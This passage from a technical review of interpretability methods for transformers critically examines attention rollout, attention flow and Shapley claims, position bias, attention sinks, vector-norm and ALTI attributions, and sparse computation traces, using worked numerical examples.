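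Ethayarajh and Jurafsky solve the maximum-flow problem once, with all the tokens of one layer sending flow at the same time, and define a group's payoff as the flow that passes through its members. They argue that because tokens in the same layer have no links between them, blocking one removes its own flow and leaves the others' unchanged. Each token then adds the same amount whichever tokens joined the group before it, and that amount is its Shapley value.

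Metzger and colleagues object that tokens with no link between them can still compete for capacity further along the graph. In their example, two tokens each feed a third node through a link of capacity 0.5, but only 0.5 can leave that node. Either token alone can send 0.5 through the node, and both together can send no more. The token added second contributes nothing, so the correct Shapley values are 0.25 each, but a single maximum flow could assign the whole 0.5 to one token.

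The objection is correct, and the three-token graph shows how much it matters. A and B both send flow through the link from B1 to C2, which has a capacity of 0.35. All three tokens together can deliver only 1, although their separate flows sum to 1.4. Solving the flow problem for every group of tokens, then averaging the flow each token adds over the six orders in which they can be added, gives A 0.21, B 0.24 and C 0.55, compared with flow scores of 0.375, 0.425 and 0.6.

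Metzger and colleagues make the claim true by changing the payoff. They compute a separate maximum flow for each token and define a group's payoff as the sum of its members' flows. The flows are then Shapley values by definition, a correspondence they call trivial. In the toy graph, the tokens' flows add up to 1.4 units, although the network can deliver only 1.

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, found another flaw in the 2021 argument, which is that a graph often has many maximum flows. In the toy graph, every maximum flow from all three tokens delivers a total of 1, but A's part can be anything from 0.05 to 0.375, depending on how the tokens divide the shared links. Rollout's division into 0.17, 0.29 and 0.54 is one of the possible maximum flows. They also solved each graph twice, the second time with every arrow reversed. The totals agreed, but the flows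 on individual links and the resulting token scores differed in every case they tried, so the explanation a user saw would have depended on how a programmer set up the graph. Shapley values are unique for a given payoff, so scores like these can't be Shapley values.

Their solution is to add a penalty to the problem, known as a log barrier:

−μ × Σ [log f + log(c − f)]

The sum runs over all links, f is the flow on a link, c is its capacity and μ is a small positive number. The penalty rises without limit as a link gets close to empty or full. The penalty makes exactly one flow best, and interchangeable tokens receive equal parts of it. In the example of the two competing tokens, neither could take the whole 0.5. This is an improvement, but the proof that the new scores are Shapley values repeats the 2021 step of fixing the flow once and defining a group's payoff as the sum of its members'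 flows, so the objection about competition still applies.

If a group's payoff is the sum of its members' scores, any scores are Shapley values, even random numbers. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also argue that raw attention and rollout cannot be Shapley values, but in that argument they let attention move to the remaining tokens when one is absent, whereas for flow they hold everything fixed. Rollout would also qualify if they held everything fixed, so the Shapley label is no reason to prefer flow.

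Even genuine Shapley values, recalculated for every group, would only divide up a quantity in the graph. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky accept that total flow does not reflect whether a prediction is correct, but think it reflects the model's confidence. Total flow into a single final state can't reflect confidence, because the weights into that state sum to 1 and the layers below can always supply that much flow. The total is therefore 1 whether the model is certain or undecided between two answers. The condition about zero scores would carry over to the model, since a state with no outgoing flow cannot affect the output through attention, but this rarely happens with softmax weights.

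We can learn about the model from Shapley values only if the payoff is the model's own output. SHAP, a widely used family of methods, estimates such values. Biccari and colleagues compared these estimates with rollout in their age-prediction models. The two rankings shared some of their top variables, but the complete rankings were only weakly correlated.

### Capacities that include gradients

Rollout and flow both ignore the output they are supposed to explain. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that rollout gives the same scores whichever output class is being explained. When a model classifies a review as positive, for example, both methods show which words received attention, but not which words counted for or against that classification.

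*Generalized attention flow*, the method of Azarkhalili and Libbrecht, can use the model's output to set the capacities. One version uses the attention weights as before. Another uses the gradient of the output with respect to each weight, and a third multiplies each weight by its gradient. The two gradient versions set negative values to zero, and all three average over heads. In the sentence "although this dog is not cute, it is very smart", the version using only attention weights spread the scores almost evenly, while the version multiplying weights by gradients highlighted "cute" and "smart".

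Azarkhalili and Libbrecht compared 14 methods on five datasets of reviews and news articles, using a BERT classifier for each and up to 5,000 texts per dataset. They masked the 10 per cent of tokens that a method ranked highest, then 20 per cent, and so on up to 90. The score is the average fall in the probability of the predicted label, so higher is better:

| Method | SST2 | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon | AG News |
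|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.383 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| Rollout | 0.322 | 0.354 | 0.260 | 0.304 | 0.249 |
| Flow, weights only | 0.371 | 0.313 | 0.398 | 0.388 | 0.352 |
| Flow, weights × gradients | 0.427 | 0.498 | 0.429 | 0.439 | 0.398 |
| Best method without flow | 0.405 | 0.371 | 0.443 | 0.434 | 0.393 |

The combined version came first on four datasets, by a wide margin on IMDB but by only 0.005 on Amazon and AG News. It also did best on those four when Azarkhalili and Libbrecht masked the lowest-ranked tokens instead, a test in which a smaller drop is better. On Yelp, older methods did better. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht attribute this to the slang and typing errors in Yelp reviews, but they didn't test that explanation.

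The original methods did not do well in the table. Rollout came last of the 14 methods on every dataset except IMDB, behind the raw attention it was meant to improve on. Flow on plain weights beat raw attention on four datasets but trailed the best methods on all of them. Nearly all of the improvement over plain-weight flow came from the gradients, since flow through gradients alone scored 0.491 on IMDB. The comparison leaves out flow without the barrier, so it doesn't show whether a unique solution makes the scores more accurate. The graph also differs from the 2020 one in that its definition includes no residual links and it sends flow to every final state, although the classifier uses only one.

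Like blank-out, masking tests only the ranking of tokens, not the links. Masking 90 per cent of the tokens also gives the classifier inputs unlike ordinary text, which may cause some of the fall in probability. The method is still slow. It took 2.3 seconds on the sentence about the dog, compared with 0.15 for rollout, though other gradient-based methods took between 1.5 and 2.7 seconds. *PR-XAI* (Azarkhalili, Li and Libbrecht, 2026) later replaced maximum flow with PageRank, an algorithm first used to rank web pages by their links, and kept the combination of weights and gradients.

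## Why path counts favour early tokens

Rollout and flow both add up paths, and in a text generator the causal mask gives early tokens far more paths than later ones. An early token can reach the final state through any of the tokens after it, while the last token can reach it only through its own position. Several papers have calculated the size of this advantage, which in a deep model can be large enough that a token's score depends more on its position than on the text.

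### Counting the routes

A route from source s to reader t takes one link per layer and, under the causal mask, never moves backward in the text. Over L layers it has to move forward t − s positions in total, and the only choice is how many of those positions to cover in each layer. The number of ways to divide t − s steps among L layers is

N = C(t − s + L − 1, L − 1)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. With two layers this comes to t − s + 1, so C2 has three routes from A, two from B and one from C, as in the table of routes for the three-token graph.

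In a model with 28 layers, the previous token has 28 routes to the final state, one for each layer where the single attention step could occur. A token 10 positions back has about 350 million routes, and Jin and colleagues give about 3 × 10²⁷ for a token 100 positions back. Only 28 of the routes from that token cover the distance in one step.

### Equal weights as a null model

These counts ignore the weights, which rollout and flow use. To see how much the counts matter to the scores, Jin and colleagues work out what happens when every link has the same weight c:

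| Score | Value for source s | Growth with distance |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | cᴸ × N | like (t − s) to the power L − 1 |
| Flow | c × (t − s + 1) | linear |
| Best single route | the same for every source | none |

Rollout adds up N routes, each with the product cᴸ. For flow, t − s + 1 links lead from the source to positions that can still reach t. Each link can carry c to its position, where the flow stays until the last layer and then moves to t. These routes share no links, so they can all carry c at once. The best single route's score doesn't depend on distance because every route consists of L identical links. This is true whether one scores a route by its product, its weakest link or, as Jin and colleagues do, the sum of the reciprocals of its weights.

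In a 28-layer model, a token 100 positions back has a flow score about 50 times that of the previous token and a rollout score about 10²⁶ times as high.

No trained model has equal weights. A token's attention weights must sum to 1, so a token with 100 sources cannot give each of them as much weight as a token with two sources can. Jin and colleagues call the calculation a "structural null". It uses no information about the text, so only the shape of the graph can make it favour early tokens. Its results can still be close to those from a real model. One of their scores treats the links as wires and measures the electrical resistance between two tokens, which falls as parallel routes are added. In two Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion parameters, they weighted the links by how sensitive each state was to the states below it. Replacing all those weights with a constant left the ranking of tokens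 almost unchanged, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.98.

When the weights sum to 1, flow cannot keep growing with distance, but it still favours early tokens. Flow from s can enter the final state only through positions s to t, so it cannot exceed the combined last-layer weight of those positions. This limit never falls as s moves earlier. In the three-token graph the limits are 1 for A, 0.95 for B and 0.6 for C. Only C reaches its limit, because flow from A and B has little chance to spread in two layers. In the instruction-tuned 1.7-billion-parameter model, which has 28 layers, Jin and colleagues found that flow equalled the limit exactly. A token's flow score there is the sum of the last-layer weights from its position to t, so no token can score higher than an earlier one, whatever the text is about.

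Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, uses a null model that respects the sum. Each token divides its attention equally among all the tokens it can read, so the third token gives each source a third. In a text of three tokens, the last token's rollout shares are then:

| | From A | From B | From C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Two layers | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
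| Two layers, half-and-half residual links | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

With one layer, every token has the same number of paths. A second layer gives A the most, and residual links bring C's count back up, which leaves the middle token with the fewest. This U shape resembles a known weakness of language models, often called "lost in the middle", in which they tend to retrieve information less reliably from the middle of a long prompt than from either end.

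Before training, queries and keys are random, so attention is roughly equal across tokens. Chowdhury used gradients on texts of 2,048 tokens to measure how strongly each input position affected the final state of an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model. The measurements matched the formula with a rank correlation of 0.99, and removing the model's position encoding made almost no difference. The trained model kept the broad U shape but added sharp peaks where one document ended and another began. So part of the position effect exists before training, and training adds effects that depend on content.

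### The pull toward the first token

Wu and colleagues show that the preference for early tokens doesn't require equal weights. Their argument can be described as a random walk that starts at the final token and steps down one layer at a time, choosing each source with a probability equal to its attention weight. Without residual links, a token's rollout share is the probability that the walk ends there. Each step either stays at the same position or moves to an earlier one, so a walk that reaches the first token cannot leave. Softmax gives the first token some weight in every layer, so with enough layers the walk almost certainly ends there, whatever the text.

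More precisely, if no permitted weight is ever smaller than ε, the share of the token at position j shrinks at least as fast as

(1 − (j − 1)ε)ᴸ

The proof assumes that the model's matrices are bounded in size, which keeps ε from falling toward zero in deeper layers. Restricting each token to a window of recent tokens slows the drift but doesn't stop it.

Many models favour nearby tokens, which works against this drift. ALiBi, one such scheme, lowers a source's score by a fixed amount m for every position of distance. Wu and colleagues show that the share of a source x positions back, in a model with T + 1 layers, is then proportional to

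C(T + x, x) × e^(−mx)

up to a constant factor. The first term counts routes and grows with distance, while the second shrinks. The share peaks at a distance of about T / (eᵐ − 1). With m = 0.8, the value in their experiments, the peak is about 22 tokens back in a 28-layer model but less than one token back in a model with two layers. The same penalty therefore keeps attention local in a shallow network and lets it drift toward earlier text in a deep one.

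Experiments on small attention-only networks, each followed by a classifier, tested the effect of depth. Each network was given eight labelled items and had to give the label of a ninth that matched one of them. Although the matching item was equally likely to be anywhere in the training lists, the trained networks did better when it came early, and this bias grew with the number of layers. Retrieval was worst in the middle only when the matching item appeared more often at both ends of the training lists. The U shape in real models may therefore come partly from how people write, as well as from the causal mask.

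The last token has the opposite problem, because it has only one route to the final state while early tokens have many. In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) put an upper limit on how much a small change in an input token can alter the final state. With the attention weights held fixed, they find that this limit is proportional to the sum over all routes of the product of their weights, much like rollout. They also compare two texts that are identical except that the second repeats the last token once more. If the position encoding fades with distance, the two final states converge as the texts get longer, until rounding error makes them identical.

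They illustrate this by asking Gemini 1.5 for single digits from long strings. It returned the first digit of "01…1" more reliably than the last digit of "1…10", and by 300 digits it was answering "one" for the last digit, which was a zero. This fits the theory, but route counts can't be the whole explanation, because alternating ones and zeros made the task easier without changing any digit's position. The theorem also gives only an upper limit on influence. The last token has only one route, but each residual link along it counts for at least 1 in the sum, so the theorem allows that token a substantial influence. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that an early token with a high limit has any influence.

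### Residual mixing that varies by layer

Large models use more of the prompt than they would if deep attention converged on the first token. Wu and colleagues left the residual connection out of their theorem and noted the mismatch with real models as an open problem. Adding the connection in the usual way, with half the weight on the residual and half on attention, doesn't help much. If the last token attends little to itself, its direct route through 28 layers has a weight of little more than 0.5²⁸, or about four billionths.

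Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, measure the mixture in each layer instead. Their matrix for a layer is

(1 − λ) I + λ A

where A describes what attention moves between tokens and λ is attention's share of the new state. They calculate λ from the lengths of three vectors:

λ = (length of new state + length of attention output − length of old state) / (2 × length of new state)

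This is the Shapley value of the attention output in a game with two players, the old state and the attention output, where the payoff is the length of their sum. Suppose the old state has length 10 and attention adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to it. The new state has length 10.05, and λ is about 0.05. If all 28 layers were like this, the last token's direct route would have a weight of at least 0.95²⁸, or 0.24. The choice of λ therefore strongly affects how much weight the last token keeps.

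A proof shows that causal masking moves rollout shares toward the start of the text with every added layer, while stronger residual links and position encodings that favour recent tokens move them toward the end. The proof assumes that later tokens never give a larger total weight to the opening stretch of a text than earlier tokens do. On average over many texts, the models came very close to satisfying this assumption. In the limit of infinite depth, the result depends on the sum of λ over all layers. If the sum is infinite, as it is for any fixed mixture, all of the share converges on the first token. If the sum is finite, later tokens keep some of their share. Real models have finitely many layers, so this limit doesn't determine what happens in them.

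The more useful evidence comes from ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters, each tested on three collections of text. Herasimchyk and colleagues measured influence by taking the gradient of the predicted token's probability with respect to each input embedding. They averaged the length of this gradient over many texts, position by position, and scaled the averages to sum to 1. They then asked how far one would have to move the rollout shares, on average, to turn them into this measured profile. The answer is a fraction of the length of the text:

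| Rollout | Distance to measured influence |
|---|---|
| No residual links | 0.62 |
| Half-and-half | 0.60 |
| λ measured in each layer | 0.09 |

In the 256-token texts, a distance of 0.62 means an average move of about 158 positions, and 0.09 means a move of about 23. The first version puts nearly all of its weight on the first token, so its distance is roughly the average position of the measured influence, which is a little past the middle of the text.

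Herasimchyk and colleagues also tried setting one embedding at a time to zero, and the distances hardly changed (0.64, 0.63 and 0.10). With 2,048 tokens, the measured mixture was still the best in every model, though in one 30-layer model it only narrowly beat the half-and-half version, 0.14 to 0.15. They also scaled the attention output up or down by a fifth in six models. In all 24 comparisons, rollout correctly predicted whether influence would shift toward the start or the end, although the shifts were usually smaller than predicted.

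This is good evidence that the fixed half-and-half split is badly wrong for text generators. But the profiles are averages by position over collections of text, so they don't test whether rollout identifies the right words in a particular prompt. For the five models that use ALiBi, the calculation uses only the mask, the distance penalty and the average λ, so it gives the same profile for every text of the same length. For the other five, it also uses averages of what attention carried. A measured λ corrects one source of position bias in rollout, but someone auditing a single answer would still need evidence that the scores identify the tokens that answer depends on.

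### Dividing the flow by position

Another remedy is to correct the score afterwards. Abnar and Zuidema suggested normalising by the receptive field, meaning the set of tokens that attention can reach. Metzger and colleagues proposed a specific rule for flow. They require that if all weights equal c, every token should score c, wherever it is. To achieve this, they divide the flow from token m toward the prediction of token n, in a text of O tokens, by

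1 + (O − (n − m)) − m

The two m terms cancel, leaving 1 + O − n, which is the same for every source, so the printed formula rescales the scores but cannot change their order. Dividing by n − m meets the requirement. This is the t − s + 1 from the equal-weights result, because the state at position n − 1 predicts token n.

The corrected divisor is right for equal weights, where flow grows without limit, but too strong for weights that sum to 1. In the three-token graph, it changes the flow scores from 0.375, 0.425 and 0.6 to 0.125, 0.21 and 0.6, which puts A even further behind. If the graph has half-and-half residual links, no other token can score higher than the last one. The last token's flow is at least 0.5 and is divided by 1. Every other token's flow is at most 1 and is divided by at least 2, so its score is at most 0.5.

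Metzger and colleagues still found that, whatever the input, the first token contributed most to the flow in GPT-2 and in DialoGPT, a model trained on Reddit conversations. They suggest that DialoGPT may have learned this from very short comments. The graph's structure is a simpler explanation, particularly if they used the divisor as printed. Many trained models also give the first token large attention weights whatever it is, so some of the preference could come from the weights.

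A better baseline might be the score a token would get under equal attention. In the three-token graph, the rollout shares for A, B and C are 0.17, 0.29 and 0.54, compared with 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44 in Chowdhury's null model. A gets about half the share expected from its position, while B and C each get a little over a fifth more than expected. This is at least the right comparison to make, but it would need testing against interventions before anyone relied on it.

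### When several paths are evidence

DeRose and colleagues treat several paths as strong evidence of influence. This rule fails in a text generator if the graph keeps every link, because the number of paths then depends on a token's position and not on the text.

A threshold makes the count depend on the text, but it doesn't remove the bias. Suppose a 28-layer graph keeps all its residual links and a random 2 per cent of the links between different tokens. The previous token then has an average of 0.56 paths to the final state, and a token 100 positions back has about 7,400. We should therefore expect thousands of paths from an early token even when the links are chosen at random.

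Path counts are more informative when the comparison holds position fixed. One can compare two models on the same text, as DeRose and colleagues did with BERT, or the same position in two texts of equal length. Even then, a low count is weak evidence against influence, because a token can have influence through just one strong route, such as the single jumps that Jin and colleagues found.

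## Weighing a link by what it carries

Path counts and path sums use only the attention weights, but one run of a model also produces the vectors that those weights multiply. Since a token's new state after attention is its old state plus one contribution for every source and head, a researcher can calculate exactly what each link added. In the three-token example, C2 drew on A1, B1 and C1 with weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Suppose that the head's value and output matrices turn these three states into vectors of very different lengths:

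| Source | Weight | Length of transformed vector | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| B1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| C1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |

B1 has seven times the weight of A1 but contributes about a seventh as much. A threshold of 0.15 on the weights would delete the link from A1, even though it carries more than the other two combined.

### Vector lengths in BERT

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring each link by the length, or *norm*, of its contribution. They ran BERT on 992 Wikipedia texts averaging 122 tokens. Judged by weights alone, BERT attended heavily to punctuation, the classification token and the separator token. These tokens generally contributed little, because BERT gave them large weights mostly where their transformed vectors were short. The rank correlation between weight and vector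 length was −0.69 for the separator, −0.34 for the classification token and −0.25 for commas and full stops.

This supports an earlier idea that a head attends to the separator when it has nothing useful to add. It also fits Hao and colleagues' finding that links with large weights on the separator barely affected BERT's predictions.

For all other tokens the correlation was −0.06, and the lengths within a head typically varied by about 22 per cent around their average. In BERT, then, weights are most misleading about a few special tokens, and less so when comparing two ordinary words. Weights also overstate how much common words like "the" contribute, because these words had shorter vectors. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with its vector length and almost none (0.06) with its weight.

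Kobayashi and colleagues also trained a German-to-English translation model and used its links to guess which German word each English word translated. Guesses based on contribution lengths agreed better with human annotations than guesses based on weights. This is good evidence that lengths pick out sensible links, although a sensible link can still have little influence on the output.

### Attention sinks

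The separator is an example of an *attention sink*, a token that draws a lot of attention from nearly every token, whatever the text. A survey, *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), describes sinks in BERT, text generators and image models, and links them to softmax, which makes a head's weights sum to 1 even when no token is useful to it. The spare weight tends to collect on a few tokens. In text generators, the usual sink is the first token. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that in five open models the sink's value vector was typically only 5 to 30 per cent as long as the median value vector in the same head.

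Other tokens can take on this role. In Llama 2, Ferrando and Voita found that the first full stop in a text often behaved like the start-of-text marker, even when it only ended an abbreviation such as "St." In most layers, attention and feed-forward blocks added almost nothing to its state. In one example, later tokens divided much of their attention between the full stop and the marker, so tracing the weights backward would repeatedly lead to that full stop.

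Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measure how much a sink adds with a signed share:

share = (z · o) / (o · o)

Here z is one contribution and o is the attention block's whole output for that reader. The shares sum to 1, and a contribution that points against the output gets a negative share. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the first token received 71 per cent of the attention on average but had a share of only 14 per cent. The table gives the same figures for the 3-billion model, so one of the rows may be a copying error. The 1-billion model shows a similar but weaker pattern, with 63 per cent of the attention and a share of 24 per cent.

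A sink can have a small share of the output and still affect the model's predictions. When Cunningham and Cirone shrank the first token's value vector in layers 2 to 30 of the 8-billion-parameter model, the predictions got steadily worse. Their explanation is that ordinary tokens' value vectors point slightly the same way, so many small weights add up to a drift in that direction. The sink's vector points slightly the other way and cancels some of the drift.

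Results from models that read images seem to conflict with this. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, studied image tokens that lie outside the object in question but receive at least 100 times an equal share of the attention on the image. In the layer where they were strongest, these tokens took 29 to 77 per cent of the attention on the image in four models, but supplied only 3 to 16 per cent of the length of the attention output. When Zhang and colleagues edited the keys so that the tokens no longer attracted attention, the models' accuracy changed by at most three percentage points, and the probabilities for the first word of the answer hardly changed.

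The two findings are compatible because the edit moved attention from one sink back to the text's own sink, whose value vector points in nearly the same direction. Cunningham and Cirone weakened the sink itself. The edit's effect on the attention map is more useful for tracing links. Before the edit, the most-attended image token was never on the object the question was about. Afterwards, it was on that object in 16 to 72 per cent of images, depending on the model.

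Some sinks pass on a lot. Most layers of Gemma-4 limit each token to a window of recent tokens, so a question placed after a large image can't attend to the usual sink at the start of the text. A few image tokens take its place, but they have ordinary-sized value vectors and dominate the attention output. The same edit changed Gemma-4's answers noticeably. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise distinguishes sinks with short value vectors from "computationally active" ones with long vectors. It would therefore be a mistake to delete every sink from the graph or to trust every large weight.

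### Different weights with the same output

Another reason to be careful with weights is that a head can produce the same output from different ones. Suppose a head's value vectors are single numbers, with values of 0 for token A, 1 for B and 2 for C. Weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 give an output of 1, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that a head's attention weights can usually change without changing its output once a text has at least two more tokens than the head's value vectors have dimensions. BERT's value vectors have 64 dimensions, so the threshold is 66 tokens. Longer texts allow more such changes, and with 512 tokens the weights can shift in at least 447 independent directions.

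Their remedy, *effective attention*, removes the part of the weights that cancels out when multiplied by the value vectors. In the example, both sets of weights reduce to 0, 0.2 and 0.4. In BERT, this removed the peak of attention on the separator in the middle layers, which fits the small contributions that Kobayashi and colleagues measured. Raw and effective attention agreed less as texts grew beyond 64 tokens.

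*On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) objects that effective weights are hard to interpret because they can be negative and need not sum to 1. In the example they sum to 0.6. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) adds to the definition the condition that an alternative set of weights should count only if the head could have produced it from its queries and keys, whereas Brunner and colleagues require only that the weights be positive and sum to 1.

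The result is also less informative about links than it first appears. If the head used weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, deleting B's link lowers the output by 0.5. If it used 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, the same deletion lowers it by only 0.2. Effective attention gives B 0.2 in both cases, so it hides this difference in B's contribution. We can calculate how much each link contributed from the weights and vectors in the actual run, but not from the output alone.

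### Sharing out the credit for a sum

Even when all the contributions are known, it isn't obvious how to turn them into scores, because vectors can reinforce or cancel one another. Ferrando and Voita use a formula from an earlier method called ALTI, which scores a vector by how close it is to the whole sum. It measures size by adding up the absolute values of a vector's entries, written ‖·‖. For a vector z that is part of a sum y:

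proximity of z = ‖y‖ − ‖z − y‖, or 0 if this is negative

importance of z = proximity of z / total proximity of all the vectors in the sum

For example, (3, 0) + (0, 1) = (3, 1), which has size 4. (3, 0) is at distance 1 from the sum, so its proximity is 4 − 1 = 3. (0, 1) is at distance 3, so its proximity is 4 − 3 = 1. Their importances are 0.75 and 0.25, which seems reasonable.

Now add (−2, 0), so that the sum becomes (1, 1), with size 2. The vector (3, 0) is at distance 3 and (−2, 0) at distance 4, so both get a proximity of 0. The vector (0, 1) is at distance 1 and receives all the credit. Yet removing (3, 0) would change the sum by 3, and removing (0, 1) would change it by only 1. Two other scores used in this research divide the credit quite differently:

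| Vector | Change in the sum if removed | ALTI importance | Share of total length | Signed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| (−2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | −1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.5 |

Each of these measures leaves something out. Length gives the exact effect of removing one vector from the sum, but not of removing several. For example, (3, 0) and (−2, 0) have half and a third of the total length, but removing both changes the sum by only 1. The signed share shows that these two vectors oppose each other, but it gives zero to any vector at right angles to the sum, however long. ALTI also gives zero to vectors that oppose the sum, so a source that steers the model away from an answer can get the same weight as one that does nothing.

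Cunningham and Cirone compared several such scores. In each head, they set the value vectors of the highest-ranked tokens to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted the text. In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, raw attention weights did worst at finding the tokens that mattered. Multiplying them by vector length helped, and taking direction into account helped more. This fits their results for the signed shares in Llama, where, excluding the first token, attention weights alone explained 45 per cent of the variation and weights multiplied by alignment explained 83 per cent.

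The ranking depends on their choice to exclude sinks from removal. When they allowed sinks to be removed, removing the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse at once. They interpret this as a failure of attention weights, which score sinks as if they were important content. But their test treats a larger drop in performance as evidence of a better score, so raw attention did very well by that standard. The results support using signed shares to rank tokens that carry content, but don't settle how to score sinks.

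### Information flow routes

The method in *Information Flow Routes* is a backward traversal that uses ALTI importance in place of attention weights. It starts from the final state of the last token and needs only the vectors from one run of the model. At each layer it works as follows:

1. Split the state after the feed-forward block into the state before it and what the block added. Score both and keep the links that exceed a threshold.
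2. Split the state after attention into the token's old state and the contributions from every source through every head. Score each one, drop the weak ones and rescale the rest.
3. Add up the scores of the heads that connect the same two tokens, and keep the links that still exceed the threshold.
4. Repeat from every state that a kept link leads to.

Treating the measured spread of the state's entries as a constant makes the rescaling inside each layer a fixed multiplication, which simplifies the sums. The attention weights are also constants here, so a token gets no credit for affecting where another token attended.

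Ferrando and Voita set the threshold at 0.03 or 0.04 for GPT-2 and 0.01 for Llama 2. Because the scores of the links into a state sum to 1, a threshold of 0.04 keeps at most 24 of them. Feed-forward links tend to score higher than attention links, partly because attention is split among many sources and heads while the feed-forward block is not split. Ferrando and Voita suggested separate thresholds for the two types of link but did not try them.

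The threshold applies to each link separately. A route of five links, each with an importance of 0.05, passes a threshold of 0.04, although the product of the five scores is about 0.0000003. A kept link is therefore important to the state directly above it, but that state may be nearly irrelevant to the prediction.

To check the routes, Ferrando and Voita compared them with *circuits*, the small sets of components that earlier researchers had identified by activation patching as responsible for a task. One task is to name the recipient at the end of a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". In GPT-2, the routes consisted largely of heads from the known circuit, but several other heads appeared in almost every route. These extra heads appeared just as often for sentences with three different names, where the task doesn't arise.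 Subtracting one set of frequencies from the other removed them, which suggests that they do general work such as passing on the previous token.

The other task is to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The original patching study compared such prompts with ones whose starting year ended in 01. Ferrando and Voita found the same heads active in both kinds of prompt. They argue that 01 is a poor comparison because the model still has to avoid 00. When they used a starting year ending in 00, the heads that handle "greater than" became less active. They conclude that patching is fragile because its results depend on the researcher's choice of template.

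That criticism is fair, but this example doesn't show that the original comparison was wrong. A head can be active in both prompts but pass on different information in each, which patching can detect and a count of active heads can't. For example, if the head supplies "later than 32" in one prompt and "later than 01" in the other, patching in the 01 version removes the information that rules out years up to 1732.

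Patching also has practical drawbacks. It needs a separate run for each component, and other parts of the model may compensate for the change and hide the component's role. Information flow routes took 5 seconds on 50 examples of the name task, compared with a published figure of 8 minutes for an automated patching method. They also work on any text, without a matched pair of prompts, so Ferrando and Voita could survey Llama 2 on ordinary sentences. In that survey, heads that draw mainly on the previous token were nearly always the most important in their layers. Heads that mattered for addition were among the least important on general web text.

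The method is fast because it doesn't intervene on the model, but this also means it doesn't establish whether the prediction depends on the routes it finds. Its agreement with known circuits is encouraging, but only shows that it finds the same heads, not the same links between tokens. Ferrando and Voita never ran the model on the routes alone or cut a route to see whether the prediction changed.

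*LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) uses the same method in an interactive display. Users can click on a prediction, adjust the threshold and see a head's contributions beside its attention weights. The comparison is useful because a sink with most of the attention weight may contribute very little. A later tool, *InTraVisTo* (Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2025), uses vector lengths only to divide the flow between attention and the old state. It divides the attention part among tokens by their average attention weights, so a sink with 70 per cent of the weight gets 70 per cent of that flow, however little it contributed.

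### Traces with a fixed number of links

Kervadec and colleagues ran models on the traced links alone. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* starts from the same graph but keeps a fixed number of links instead of applying a threshold. It also uses a simpler score, the size of a link's vector as a share of the total size of all the vectors entering the same state.

The search is *best-first*. It starts with the links into the last token's final state and takes the one with the highest score. The links into the state it reaches then join the candidates, and the search again takes the highest-scoring candidate, from whatever layer, until it has used up the budget. Like information flow routes, it compares links by their importance to the state directly above, so a link that supplies 90 per cent of a minor state comes before one that supplies 20 per cent of the final state.

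The test covered ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and about 5,000 short Wikipedia passages. For each passage, Kervadec and colleagues extracted traces of 26 sizes, from 0.001 to 80 per cent of all links. For each trace, they set all links outside it to zero, ran the model again and compared its next-token probabilities with the original ones. About 0.1 per cent of the links was enough to recover the most likely token. About 1 per cent recovered the tokens that together held 40 to 60 per cent of the probability. Recovering much more than 60 per cent of the probability took roughly ten times as many links.

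These percentages make the traces sound smaller than they are, because weak attention links make up nearly the whole graph. At the 0.1 per cent size, about half the kept links were attention links, 30 per cent were residual and 20 per cent were feed-forward. In the graph for a 100-token prompt described earlier, such a trace would have about 5,000 links, including about a quarter of all the residual links and a third of the feed-forward links, but only one attention link in 2,000. Attention between tokens is therefore much sparser in these traces than the rest of the computation.

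The required size also varied with the text. Models tended to need more links when their next-token predictions were less certain, although the average correlation was only 0.22. The number of links that is enough for one prompt may therefore be too small for another.

Vector size worked better as a score than a version of the ALTI score or the angle between a link's vector and the state. Cunningham and Cirone seem to have found the opposite about direction, but their test was different. They set the chosen value vectors to zero in every layer and left everything else in place, while Kervadec and colleagues kept only the chosen links. The ALTI version also differed from the original formula. It raised all the proximities until the lowest was zero, instead of setting the negative ones to zero, which gives some credit to links that the original would exclude. In the example with three vectors,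 (3, 0) would score 0.25 instead of 0.

If the model can produce nearly the same prediction using only the links in a trace, those links are *sufficient*, but they may not be *necessary*. When a model gets the same fact through two separate routes, either route may be sufficient, and cutting only one may change nothing. A trace that contains only one of them would still reproduce the prediction but omit part of what the prediction depended on.

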